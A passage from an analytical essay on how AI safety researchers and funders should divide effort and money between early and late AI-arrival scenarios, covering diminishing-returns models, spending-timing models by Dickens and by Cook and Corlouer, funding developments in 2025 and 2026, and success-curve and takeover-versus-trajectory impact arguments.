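Values near that point are quite plausible. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, examined publication data from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. A logarithmic law fitted well except in the disciplines' early phases, when a square-root law seemed to fit better. AI safety was a young field in 2015. But the study measured returns by counting first-rate contributors, which Cotton-Barratt points out may be a poor proxy for progress.

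One of Cotton-Barratt's own simulations also comes close to the break-even point. It has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and researchers work on all the unsolved ones at once. When the total work rises from 1,000 units to 2,000, the value of an extra unit falls by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns, which corresponds to a *k* of about 0.49. Returns fall more slowly because fewer problems remain and each gets more attention. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9, which is close to logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the slower decline is realistic, since more work in a field usually leads to more questions.

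Grant-makers use other values. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Open Philanthropy modelled the returns to the charity evaluator GiveWell with an exponent of 0.375, although it tends to treat returns to grant-making as logarithmic by default. The post explains that such exponents can arise when there are few excellent ways to spend money and very many mediocre ones, because quality then declines slowly as a funder works down the list. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt preferred the logarithmic model for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs, but allowed that funding research might be different, because a funder can always find more mediocre research to pay for. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) also argues that returns fall less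 steeply than people often think. None of these sources measures returns to AI safety research, but they suggest that *k* = 1 is a convenient default rather than an established fact.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable and safety research. Gan observes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so the paper's numerical scenario assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Under these assumptions, a 20-fold increase in that share, from 5% to 100%, makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast.

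Under Gan's assumption, returns diminish because too much effort arrives in the same month. A field that keeps the same staff for ten times as long does not have this problem, so crowding gives no reason to value a person-year less in a later scenario. The near-term argument depends on good ideas running out as work accumulates. If crowding is the main cause of diminishing returns instead, it may even count against near-term work, because a field that hurries to meet an early deadline has to do more at once.

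With square-root returns, a tenfold difference in total work gives a leverage advantage of about 3.2. That is close to the threefold multiplier Levin used for the years before 2029, and about a third of the tenfold advantage under logarithmic returns.

### The total that counts

The median estimate of ten for r(L)/r(S) also has a technical problem. Cotton-Barratt notes that the value of an extra unit of work depends on the average of 1/r, not on the average of r. When nobody knows how much work a later scenario will receive, the average of 1/r can be very different from the reciprocal of the average of r.

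Suppose a near-term scenario is certain to get 100 units of work, while a later one is equally likely to get 1,900 if the field flourishes or 100 if a slump in AI empties it. The later scenario gets 1,000 units on average, ten times as many. But an extra unit of work on it is worth 1/1,900 if the field flourishes and 1/100 if it empties, which averages to about 1/190. Averaging these values instead of the amounts of work lowers the near-term advantage from neglectedness from 10 to 1.9, and the direct-work model's result from 3.3 to 0.63. A moderate chance that the field collapses is therefore enough to reverse the result, because nearly all the value of extra work on the later scenario comes from the worlds where few others are doing it.

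AI systems may also do much of the work. *Neglectedness should account for AI labour*, a short online post, argues that the total effort on a problem should include their future work. Estimates of r that count only people could be badly wrong. If people do 400 person-years of work before an early deadline and 4,000 before a late one, the ratio is ten. If AI systems add the equivalent of 10,000 person-years shortly before the deadline in both scenarios, the totals become 10,400 and 14,000, and the ratio falls to about 1.35. With the other medians unchanged, near-term work is then worth less than half as much as later work. The ratio stays at ten only if AI systems also do ten times as much in the later scenario.

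The post lists kinds of work for which people cannot count on this help. Some problems have a deadline before the AI labour arrives, such as a test that must be finished before a company releases a model. Others must be solved before AI systems reach a certain level of ability, such as how to monitor an AI's reasoning well enough to put human-level AI to work safely. AI systems may also be bad at some tasks or not trustworthy enough for them, and companies may not assign AI to problems that look obscure or conflict with their interests. For work like this, the human totals are still the right ones to compare, and the near-term argument is weakened less.

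### Do early workers only take the easy tasks?

The reply to Ord's 2014 essay that the two effects should cancel out is correct about something, as an example with numbers shows.

Suppose each task in a field takes one person a year, and each task's value is 60 divided by its rank, so the values are 60, 30, 20, 15 and so on. Without extra help, the field finishes three tasks before an early deadline or twelve before a late one. A new researcher joins today and takes the task worth 60. Everyone else moves one place down the list, so the field finishes four tasks or thirteen. The researcher therefore adds the value of the fourth task, 15, if the deadline is early, or the value of the thirteenth, 4.6, if it is late.

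The same researcher could have joined last and done the fourth or the thirteenth task personally, with the same effect, so the objection holds within each world. But it does not affect the difference between 15 and 4.6, which comes from how far down the list the field gets before the deadline. Cotton-Barratt's 1/*x* already accounts for displacement, because it gives the value of an addition to the final total, not the value of the particular task someone does.

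The example assumes that extra work doesn't change what others do. Cotton-Barratt makes this assumption for simplicity in a post on valuing research that others would eventually have done, and explains how it might fail. In the very short term, extra work probably has little effect on others' contributions. In the medium term, it may attract people by showing that the area is worthwhile. In the long term, it may drive some away because the best opportunities are gone. Later scenarios leave more time for both reactions, so the direct-work model could be wrong about them in either direction.

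Early work can have value even when it displaces later work. If the field solves the later problem well before its deadline, one extra unit of early work lets somebody else stop a unit sooner and do something useful instead. Cotton-Barratt suggests counting the freed resources at perhaps 80% of their normal value if the people who control them would spend them slightly less well, and expects this adjustment to rarely change an estimate by more than a factor of two. The adjustment adds a little to the value of preparing for later scenarios, and less for near-term ones because there is less time to finish early.

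The commenter who raised the objection under the Global Priorities Project essay also made an exception to it. If the amount of safety work increases because of the work people have already done, and not simply as time passes or AI improves, then doing the easy tasks sooner moves the whole field forward. The commenter thought this might be true of a technology like cultured meat but not of AI safety research. The growth model and the direct-work model differ on this same point. If the commenter is right about AI safety, the direct-work model, which favours near-term work, is the better guide.

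### Dividing a fixed staff

So far the models have compared one extra unit of work on each problem. A planner with a whole staff also has to decide how to divide their time. In one example from the debate, only 500 people will ever work on AI safety, and the deadline is equally likely to be ten or twenty years away. As with the 100 researchers earlier, an even split at the start gives the early scenario much less work in total, 2,500 person-years against 7,500. To give both 5,000, everyone has to work on the early scenario for the entire first decade.

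This makes an even split look like neglect of the early scenario, but it does not explain why equal totals should be the aim. Logarithmic returns supply the reason. Let *p* be the probability of the early deadline, T1 the time until then, and T2 the further time until the late one. Let *a* be the share of effort that goes to the early scenario until T1. With constant staff, and no use for either kind of work in the other scenario, the planner wants to maximise

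*p* × ln(*a*T1) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *a*)T1 + T2)

At the best split, moving a little effort from one scenario to the other gains nothing, so

*p* / (*a*T1) = (1 − *p*) / ((1 − *a*)T1 + T2)

which gives

*a* = *p*(T1 + T2) / T1

The share is capped at 1. Below that cap, the early scenario gets a fraction *p* of all the work people would do by the late deadline. All of that work has to happen before T1, so its share of present effort is larger than *p*.

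With deadlines in ten and twenty years, the early scenario's share of present effort, *a*, is twice its probability, *p*. A 10% scenario gets 20% of present effort, and a 50% scenario gets all of it. In the 10% case, the early scenario ends up with 1,000 person-years and the later one with 9,000. An extra person-year then has nine times as much leverage in the early scenario, which is the ratio at which a 10% scenario breaks even.

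How much the exact share matters depends on the problem. If the problem's difficulty is somewhere between 100 and 100,000 person-years, as in the earlier illustration, the overall chances of success in the 10% case are as follows.

| Share of present effort on the early scenario | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% |
| 10% | 61.7% |
| 20% | 62.0% |
| 30% | 61.8% |
| 50% | 60.9% |
| 100% | 56.6% |

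Anything between 10% and 30% is nearly as good as the best split. Ignoring the early scenario loses 2 percentage points, and treating it as certain loses more than 5. In this example, avoiding the extremes matters more than getting the extra weight exactly right.

The formula assigns a larger share of people to the early scenario when its deadline is nearer. If the early scenario is two years away and the later one still twenty, *a* is ten times *p*, so everybody works on a 10% scenario for two years. The totals are again 1,000 and 9,000 person-years. But the formula treats a person-year as equally useful whether the work is squeezed into two years or spread over ten, which ignores crowding and the steps that have to happen in order. It therefore probably overstates how much effort is worthwhile for very near deadlines.

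The result also depends on how fast returns diminish. With square-root returns and deadlines in ten and twenty years, the best share for a 10% scenario falls from 20% to about 2.4%. The share exceeds 10% only if *k* is above about 0.75. So a planner who believes returns diminish slowly should give this scenario less attention than its probability suggests. When the two deadlines are equally likely, the early one gets all present effort for any positive *k*.

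The best share for near-term work rises if that work also helps in the later scenario, and falls if later-scenario work helps in the early one. If a fraction *t* of the value of near-term work carries over to the later scenario, the best share becomes *p*(T1 + T2) / ((1 − *t*)T1). The 10% scenario then gets 30% of present effort if a third of the value carries over, and 40% if half does. If more than about 18% of the value of later-scenario work carries over to the early scenario, the best share for specialised near-term work in this example is zero, because that work already gives the early scenario enough.

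Staff growth raises the near-term share. If the 500 people become 1,000 for the second decade, the later scenario will receive more work whatever the planner does now, and the share for a 10% early scenario rises from 20% to 30%. This assumes the growth happens by itself. If it depends on recruitment in the first decade, some of the present staff must recruit, and the result moves back towards that of the growth model.

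The rule applies to total effort, including past work, so earlier research also affects how new effort should be divided. Suppose the 500 people inherit 1,000 person-years of research. If all of it is useful only for the later scenario, the best near-term share in the 10% case is 22%. If it is useful only for the early scenario, the best share is 2%, because that scenario already has nearly all the work it should get. A researcher choosing a project in 2026 therefore needs to consider how the field divides its time as well as the probability of early AI. If the rest of the field already spends 40% of its time on the early scenario and should spend 20%, the next person does more good by preparing for the later one.

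## Models of when to spend money

A funder who makes no grants in 2026 still has the money in 2027, plus whatever it has earned, whereas a researcher cannot save a year of work for later. By saving, a funder gives up influence in near-term scenarios and gets more influence in later ones.

Whether to save money or spend it now depends on the return. Suppose a dollar of research is equally useful at any time before AI arrives and useless afterwards. At 5% a year above inflation, a dollar grows to $1.63 in ten years, so saving it that long is better than spending it now if the chance that AI arrives in the meantime is below 39%. At 20% a year it grows to $6.19, and saving is better if that chance is below 84%. So even someone who thinks AI will probably arrive within ten years may have a reason to wait. Diminishing returns favour spreading the money out, because a funder who spends everything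 in one year has to pay for poor projects as well as good ones. Several people have tried to work out how fast to spend it.

### Spending once a decade

Michael Dickens, who writes about charitable giving, began with models that did not clearly favour giving now or later. *Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (Dickens 2020) found that giving later looked better if nobody else was spending money and the movement of donors was not growing. More outside spending or faster growth favoured giving now.

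Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, then asked whether donors who expect AI sooner should spend faster. In the model, donors share a fixed pool of capital. Once a decade they decide how much to spend on safety research, and they invest the rest. They don't know when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board, will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. Both quantities follow log-normal distributions, so each is as likely to be more than twice its median as less than half of it. Everyone dies if AGI arrives before the donors have funded enough research. Otherwise, humanity survives and the donors can put their remaining money to good use.

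If the median date for AGI is around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI has still not arrived. If the median is a hundred years away, donors should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. Expecting AGI sooner therefore means spending faster, though even the ten-year case leaves most of the money invested.

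The donors hold back largely because money left over after AGI still has value in the model. In an earlier draft, leftover money was worth nothing, and the donors spent much more of their money each decade, in some conditions all of it. The direction of the result was the same in both versions, but the 5% figure depends as much on what money can do after AGI as on when AGI arrives.

In reply to a reader, Dickens also applied the model to labour, replacing investment with recruitment and training. If the movement has 1% of the capacity it needs, capacity-building returns 20% a year and the median date for AGI is 2050, the best plan is to only build capacity until 2050. This takes Ord's 2014 advice to an extreme, since it leaves no direct research in the half of cases where AGI comes before 2050. It makes sense within the model because such a small movement would almost certainly fail in those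 cases anyway. Dickens was not sure that this version represented labour correctly.

### Buying research and influence

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model. In this model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence. Research covers the knowledge, people and tools that would make AGI safe if the funder's side had full control of it. Influence is the degree of control that side actually has, for example through personal connections or government policy.

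1. The fund grows by its return and shrinks by what the funder spends. Cook's guess was $4 billion at the start, growing by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%.
2. Each year's new research equals research spending to the power 0.3, so doubling the spending buys only 1.23 times as much. About 3% of the existing stock becomes useless each year.
3. New influence equals influence spending to the power 0.2, times existing influence to the power 0.3, times a competition factor. That factor falls as more groups try to sway AI developers. Cook set it at 1 for 2015 and 0.6 for 2022, with an eventual floor of 0.02, at which influence costs fifty times as much as in 2015. Influence also fades, losing half its value in about 2.8 years.
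4. Research and influence together make up preparedness, *S*. A further setting controls how well one can replace the other.
5. If AGI arrives in a given year, the probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀))), where *S*₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance and *l* sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped, so extra preparedness helps most when the odds are middling.
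6. For each year, the model multiplies the probability that AGI arrives then by the probability of success. It adds up the results, with a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes that could make the work pointless.

The funder wants the spending path with the highest total. Cook and Corlouer look for it with optimal control theory, the mathematics of making choices over time when each choice changes the later options. Along the best path, the funder cannot gain by moving a little money from one year to another, or between research and influence. Cook and Corlouer had to solve the equations numerically, and they warn that the method does not always find the best path.

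They ran the model for three median dates and three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard one. In the table, the first figure is the average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The gain is how much better the best path does than spending a constant 4% a year, split equally between research and influence.

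| Difficulty | 2030 median | 2040 median | 2050 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (gain 37.6%) | 18% (gain 18.4%) | 15% (gain 11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (gain 39.3%) | 12% (gain 14.9%) | 10% (gain 12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (gain 12.3%) | 8% (gain 5.85%) | 5% (gain 1.55%) |

The gains are proportional, so a 15% gain would raise a 20% chance of success to 23%, not to 35%. Cook and Corlouer are not entirely consistent about these figures, since they also give 6.5% as the spending rate for the hard 2050 case and a gain of about 30% for the medium 2040 case.

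Every rate in the table is higher than the rate at which funders were spending in 2022, which Cook and Corlouer put at 3% a year at most. An earlier median date always means faster spending, but the effect of difficulty depends on the date. With a 2030 median, a harder problem calls for faster spending, because the funder has to reach the steep part of the curve quickly to reach it at all. If the median is 2040 or 2050, it calls for slower spending, probably because the fund has time to grow first. The size of the fund matters for the same reason. A funder with a tenth of the money does better to save, while one with ten times as much should spend at a much higher rate.

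The highest rates also assume that the funder knows a good deal, and the case for spending 30% a year requires confidence in an early date. A month after publication, Cook reran the model with nearly all the inputs uncertain. The best constant rate was then 4–6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The simulation used few samples, but it suggests that a funder this uncertain should spend close to the 4% used for comparison.

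The same work contains a second model, better suited to people and organisations than to money. In this model, a community can build up skills, trust and staff, or it can "crunch", using them up on direct work that soon loses its value. With a median AGI date of 2030, the best rate of crunching is 5–10% of capacity a year. With the later medians, it is at most about 3%. In every case, the heaviest crunching starts after the most likely year for AGI. One reader found this so odd that it might count against the model. Cook and Corlouer explain that it is better to wait as long as the community is growing faster than the probability of AGI is falling.

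They also point out that their log-normal curves start at zero and so give very little probability to AGI in the first few years. A funder who takes those years seriously should spend faster at first than these results indicate. This seriously limits the model's usefulness for judging near-term scenarios.

### When saving wins despite an early date

Cook and Corlouer looked for cases in which a funder who expects AGI by about 2030 should still save for later. They found only a few. In these cases, the chance of success must be very low now but rise steeply at a level of preparedness that the funder can reach in the next few decades. The discount rate must also be low, and influence must either stay fairly cheap or not matter much. In their example, the median AGI date is 2030, the discount rate is 0.5% a year, research can largely replace influence, and the chance of success would be 0.1%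 if AGI arrived immediately.

In such a case, near-term scenarios are close to hopeless whatever the funder does. The argument for favoring near-term scenarios depends on the early problem being not much harder, which is false here. The funder can therefore reasonably save for the later date even if it expects the earlier one.

With a median AGI date of 2050, the model sometimes favours spending quickly instead, as a bet on early AGI. It does so when research is a poor substitute for influence and influence either fades fast or soon becomes expensive. The second condition could easily hold if companies and governments settle their approach to AI in the next few years. Cook and Corlouer wanted more people to study this case because such a bet can only be made now.

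### The cost of being wrong about the date

Cook later used the model to estimate the value of a better forecast. The follow-up compares a short timeline (median 2027) with a medium one (median 2039). In the model, a funder plans as though one timeline were certain, then becomes convinced of the other and changes the plan.

Cook's summary gives a gain of about 40% for a funder who moves from the medium timeline to the short one and 20% for the opposite change, but in the worked example the larger gain comes from moving to the medium timeline. If the short timeline is right, switching from the medium-timeline plan to the short-timeline plan raises the chance of success from 17.8% to 21.3%, a relative gain of 20%. If the medium timeline is right, the opposite switch raises it from 12.7% to 17.2%, a relative gain of 35%. Cook probably reversed the two cases in the summary, since the example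 fits Cook's remark that better forecasts are worth most to people already convinced of short timelines.

If so, Delaney's point about option value does not apply to money, because a funder who prepares for 2028 and has spent nearly everything by 2029 will have little left for later plans.

Small errors matter much less. When the funder's confidence in the short timeline changes by less than ten percentage points, the gain from replanning is close to zero, and even a move from 40% to 60% makes little difference. Cook added that funders in 2022 were spending less than the best plan for the medium timeline, so people were right to push for faster spending whichever forecast they believed.

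### What the models leave out

Cook and Corlouer considered the treatment of outside research their model's biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines. The model counts only the research that the funder pays for. If universities and companies do very little safety research, this omission hardly matters. If they do a great deal, they may solve the problem without the funder, in which case the timing of grants doesn't matter. The model handles the interesting cases in between badly. It also assumes that spending cannot delay AGI and that returns to spending never change.

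The inputs have little support. Users can set roughly forty of them, and Cook reported thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more".

Trammell, who has himself modeled how philanthropists should spread their spending over time, skimmed the work and found it roughly on the right track for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. But he found mistakes that he thought made the numerical conclusions unreliable. One concerned the "fire alarm", an optional feature in which the funder learns shortly before AGI exactly when it will arrive. Cook and Corlouer had found that a six-month alarm, with 10% of the money available to spend, raised the model's measure of success by 36%, and that a one-year alarm with 20% available raised it by 56%.

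In the model, the relative value of spending before and after the alarm wrongly depends on the unit of money. Research spending has an exponent of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. If we ignore everything in the model except these exponents, a $100 million grant counted in millions of dollars buys 3.2 times as much research before the alarm as after it. Counted in single dollars, the same grant buys 100 times as much before the alarm, and counted in billions, it buys more after the alarm than before. Cook replied that this mistake does not affect the main results, which assume no spending after an alarm, but had not yet worked through Trammell's other points. The 36% and 56% figures do depend on spending after an alarm, so they deserve little trust.

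Trammell's broader objection is that any funder who controls only part of the money has to consider how others will respond, which turns the problem into a game. If a small donor moves a $10 million grant from 2030 to 2026, a large funder who sees those projects already paid for may spend $10 million less in 2026 and $10 million more in 2030, leaving each year's total unchanged. If the large funder does not react, and total spending in 2026 is too low, the small donor should probably give everything at once. The best spending rate for the whole field is therefore a poor guide to what one donor should do. Cook thought that AI safety funders' goals were similar enough to treat them as one actor. That may have been a fair approximation when a few donors provided nearly all the money, but it has become less accurate as new donors arrive.

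Another reader doubted that there were enough good projects to spend 30% a year on. Much faster spending might do harm, for example by giving the movement a reputation for wasting money.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

The inputs from 2022 are out of date. Cook's estimates assumed that donors connected to effective altruism held $32.3 billion, but $17 billion of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the next month. The growth rate of about 20% came from the same total. Without Bankman-Fried's money, growth since 2015 would have been about 6% a year, and in the model slower growth lowers the best rate of spending. On the other hand, many people now expect AI sooner. A 2030 median was eight years away in 2022, and eight years from 2026 is 2034, about the date Forethought advises funders to aim at.

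The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has sharply increased its commitments. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its president, Emily Oehlsen, reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, a quarter of the fund that Cook imagined for AI risk in 2022.

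Oehlsen's two main reasons are that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that a wave of new donations may be on the way. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving expects money they receive today to be worth more than money they receive in two years. It has also set up a team to plan specifically for transformative AI arriving within the next few years, while its other AI teams plan for a range of dates.

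Staff, more than money, now limit how fast Coefficient Giving can spend. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, from May 2026, people at Coefficient Giving wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few advisers were available to find and check projects. They wrote that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, money that would otherwise usually sit in an account for another year. One puzzled reader listed five established organisations that could each use another $10 million. The reply was that some of them wanted a wider range of funders, some of the extra work fell below the bar for funding, and some were waiting in a queue. Dickens's 2021 model assumes that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly, but the shortage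 of grantmakers prevents this. A funder who plans to save now and later spend 30% a year will need enough staff to do it.

Some people still argue for saving. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss research in progress. They think markets have not priced in transformative AI, so investors who take it seriously could multiply their money by 10 to 100. They also argue that philanthropists need not spend their money before AGI arrives, and should spend most of it during the intelligence explosion, when AI systems are rapidly improving AI.

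If they are right, funders can save without giving up on near-term scenarios. Cook and Corlouer's fund grows at the same rate whenever AGI arrives, but shares in AI companies would probably rise fastest if AI comes soon. In the simple calculation at the start of this section, a tenfold return makes saving the better choice unless the money has a more than 90% chance of arriving too late. So the disagreement is mostly about whether such returns are realistic and what money could still buy by then.

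Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* disputes what the saved money could buy. It argues that people will already have lost much of their influence by the time MacAskill wants to spend, and that handing AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment looks a lot like letting AI take over. It favors spending while humans still hold power, partly because donations now create more opportunities one to five years later. The reply acknowledges that MacAskill would still fund the good opportunities that exist today, which he puts at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so the practical gap is smaller than it sounds. But the reply holds that there are many more such opportunities, and cites the $20 billion that people will spend on the 2026 American elections.

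Dickens returned to the question in May 2026, this time as a personal decision about how much of a donor-advised fund, an account for charitable giving, to give away each year. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) assumes that money stops mattering after the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world. If the date were known, Dickens would give equal amounts every year until then. If the singularity were equally likely to come in five or ten years, Dickens would spread half the fund over five years and half over ten, giving 15% of the original fund in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. With a smooth distribution and a median of seven years, the first year's share is around 20%, and it falls after that.

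Dickens's 2021 model gave a spending rate of 5% a year for a median timeline of ten years. The shorter median explains only part of the increase, since even a known ten-year deadline would mean spending 10% a year under the new rule. Much of the rest comes from treating leftover money as worthless. The new model also leaves out investment returns. One commenter thought specialised AI funds could earn 50–100% a year. Dickens, who assumes 5% above inflation, answered that a fund's recent success is no reason to expect further success, because other investors can see the same record and prices already reflect it.

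The new donations may be very large but slow to arrive. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 IPO price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, but *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that much of its AI safety research will stay inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving. The foundation that controls OpenAI held about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and had granted about $41 million that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That is about 0.02% of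 its assets, but the ratio is a poor guide to the foundation's plans because it began the year with only $14 million on hand.

*We need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues that individual donors should give before large new funders arrive. Those funders will at first choose from organisations that already exist, so a small donor who helps to start one in 2026 may determine where much larger sums go later. Waiting has a clear advantage because donors will know more. But in a discussion of *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, one participant suggested that people learn mainly by trying things, so spending now produces much of the knowledge that others are waiting for.

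The expected wave of donations would be a reason to give early even if everyone knew that AI would arrive in 2045. If yearly funding will rise tenfold whatever one donor does, and returns are logarithmic, a dollar given before the increase does about ten times as much good as a dollar given after it. This argument relies on a forecast of other people's giving, which could also be wrong, since the new donors may prefer global health or medical research. Donors whose money is tied up do not have to wait to support AI safety. *We need unhobbled donors* suggests that Anthropic employees borrow against their future giving, or that one donor give to AI safety now in exchange for another's promise to support a different cause later.

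## How much is at stake in early and late scenarios

A grant or a year of research does little good in a scenario where people would almost certainly avoid a catastrophe without it, or where nothing could save them. It also does less good if the future it protects would be a bad one. Early and late scenarios may differ in both respects, which could strengthen or reverse the case for near-term work.

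### How likely people are to succeed

Yudkowsky explained the idea behind S-shaped success curves in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. An investor asks a security expert to advise a company that is building trading drones and has hardly thought about security. The investor says that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. The expert answers that effort tends to multiply the odds of success rather than add percentage points. Good advice might improve this company's odds fivefold, from 1,000,000 to 1 against to 200,000 to 1 against, but its chance of success would still round to zero. The same fivefold improvement would raise another project's chance of success from 15% to 47%.

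If each unit of work multiplies the odds by the same small factor, the number of percentage points it adds is proportional to

*p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the chance of success within a scenario, not the probability of the scenario. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.0099 when the chance of success is 1%, 0.09 when it is 10% and 0.25 when it is 50%. A unit of work therefore does about 25 times as much good at 50% as at 1%, and about 2.8 times as much as at 10%. Work does as little good at 99% as at 1%, because the product is the same.

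People who disagree about the danger can reach opposite conclusions using this formula. Near-term work is the better choice if the probability of early arrival is higher than the break-even probability in the table. The last column assumes logarithmic returns and ten times as much total work in the late scenario.

| Chance of success if AI comes early | Chance of success if AI comes late | Break-even probability, equal total work | Break-even probability, ten times as much work in the late scenario |
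|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 50% | 74% | 22% |
| 1% | 50% | 96% | 72% |

Someone who thinks only early arrival is dangerous (the first row) should work on near-term scenarios even if they are fairly sure that AI is decades away. If they instead think early arrival is nearly hopeless (the last row), they should work on later scenarios even if they consider early arrival more likely than not. A tenfold advantage from neglectedness would change this only if they were more than 72% sure that AI will arrive early.

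Delaney calls the first argument "firefighting" and the second "playing to your outs". In poker, an out is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one. The post *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* discusses Yudkowsky's remark that it is hard to stay motivated when doubling humanity's chances only takes them from 0% to 0%. Someone choosing between scenarios can respond by focusing on one where doubling the chances would matter.

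The firefighting argument is slightly weaker than it looks. In Delaney's example, half the danger comes from the earliest fifth of a person's timeline. The chance of catastrophe, *p*, might then be 40% if AI arrives in that fifth and 10% if it arrives later. Leverage is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 in the early part and 0.09 in the later part, so near-term work has only 2.7 times the leverage in a scenario a quarter as likely. Before accounting for neglectedness, the next unit of work therefore does 1.5 times as much good on the later scenarios. A fairly small advantage in neglectedness is enough to make near-term work the better choice.

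### Hard problems and neglected ones

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised technical safety researchers to focus on a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or less. Their reason was again neglectedness. A reader asked whether the advice depended on where each scenario lay on an S-shaped curve. The reply was yes, but only modestly, because nobody had robust arguments about how hard the problem was. The reply also suggested that such a curve is most plausible with a logarithmic horizontal axis, in which case extra work probably does more good towards the left end than in the middle.

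On a logarithmic axis, each doubling of the total work multiplies the odds by the same factor. The value of one more unit is then proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*) / *x*

where *x* is the total work in the scenario. So the reason for a low chance of success matters as much as the chance itself. Take a near-term scenario with a 1% chance and a later one with a 50% chance. If both get the same amount of work, and the near-term problem is simply harder, near-term work has a twenty-fifth of the leverage. If the two problems are equally hard and the odds of success are proportional to the total work, the near-term chance is low because that scenario gets only a ninety-ninth as much work. Near-term work then has about four times the leverage.

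A good argument for giving up on near-term scenarios therefore has to show that the early problem is hard in itself, for example because AI would improve too fast for any known safety method. Showing that hardly anyone will have worked on the problem is not enough. Cotton-Barratt left *p*(1 − *p*) out of his 2015 models because he assumed almost complete ignorance about difficulty.

A middling chance of success can also be misleading. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* presents a thought experiment about millions of civilisations like ours and the fraction of survivors that go on to flourish. Someone who puts our own chance at about 50% may think each such civilisation could easily flourish or fail to. Or they may think nearly all of them flourish or nearly none do, without knowing which.

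The same distinction applies to AI takeover. If a 50% chance of success means the problem is equally likely to be easy (99% success) or nearly impossible (1% success), then extra work has the leverage of the 1% and 99% cases, which is a twenty-fifth of what the formula gives for 50%. The break-even figures in the table therefore depend on the assumption that a 50% scenario really could go either way.

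### Two kinds of impact

The curve concerns the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, not the value of what follows. MacAskill and Mia Taylor, who wrote Forethought's January 2026 note, think that earlier arguments about leverage overlooked this. They measure the value of the future on a scale where 0 is a future after an AI takeover and 1 is the best future that humanity could achieve, and they distinguish two ways to improve it:

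takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in the value of that future × chance of avoiding a takeover

Research that makes AI systems less likely to seize control has takeover impact. Preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup has trajectory impact, as does improving how societies reason about new problems. Many projects have both kinds of impact, but MacAskill and Taylor treat them separately for simplicity.

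Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80% and a future without one is worth 0.25. Raising the chance by one percentage point adds 0.0025 to the expected value of the future. Raising that future's value by 0.01 adds 0.008, about three times as much, because the gain applies in the 80% of cases where people avoid a takeover. The second change may be much harder to achieve.

The note's three scenarios for fully automated AI research differ in more than their dates.

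- In the 2027 scenario, AI systems improve quickly, mainly by writing better software. One company or government might therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else could resist it. People would have little time to put human-level AI to work on safety before much more capable systems arrived.
- In the 2035 scenario, an American project probably still leads, but it may belong to a different company or to the government, and China has a substantial chance of leading instead. Society has had a decade to get used to AI at the level of early 2026 or better.
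- In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. AI is part of ordinary economic life, and progress after automation is probably slower than in the other two scenarios.

Only the 2027 scenario is close. Its deadline was almost two years away when the note came out and about thirteen months away by December 2026.

### Estimating the value of the future

To estimate how good the future would be in each scenario, MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible. They then multiply the probabilities of avoiding each of four kinds of failure, given no takeover and none of the earlier failures.

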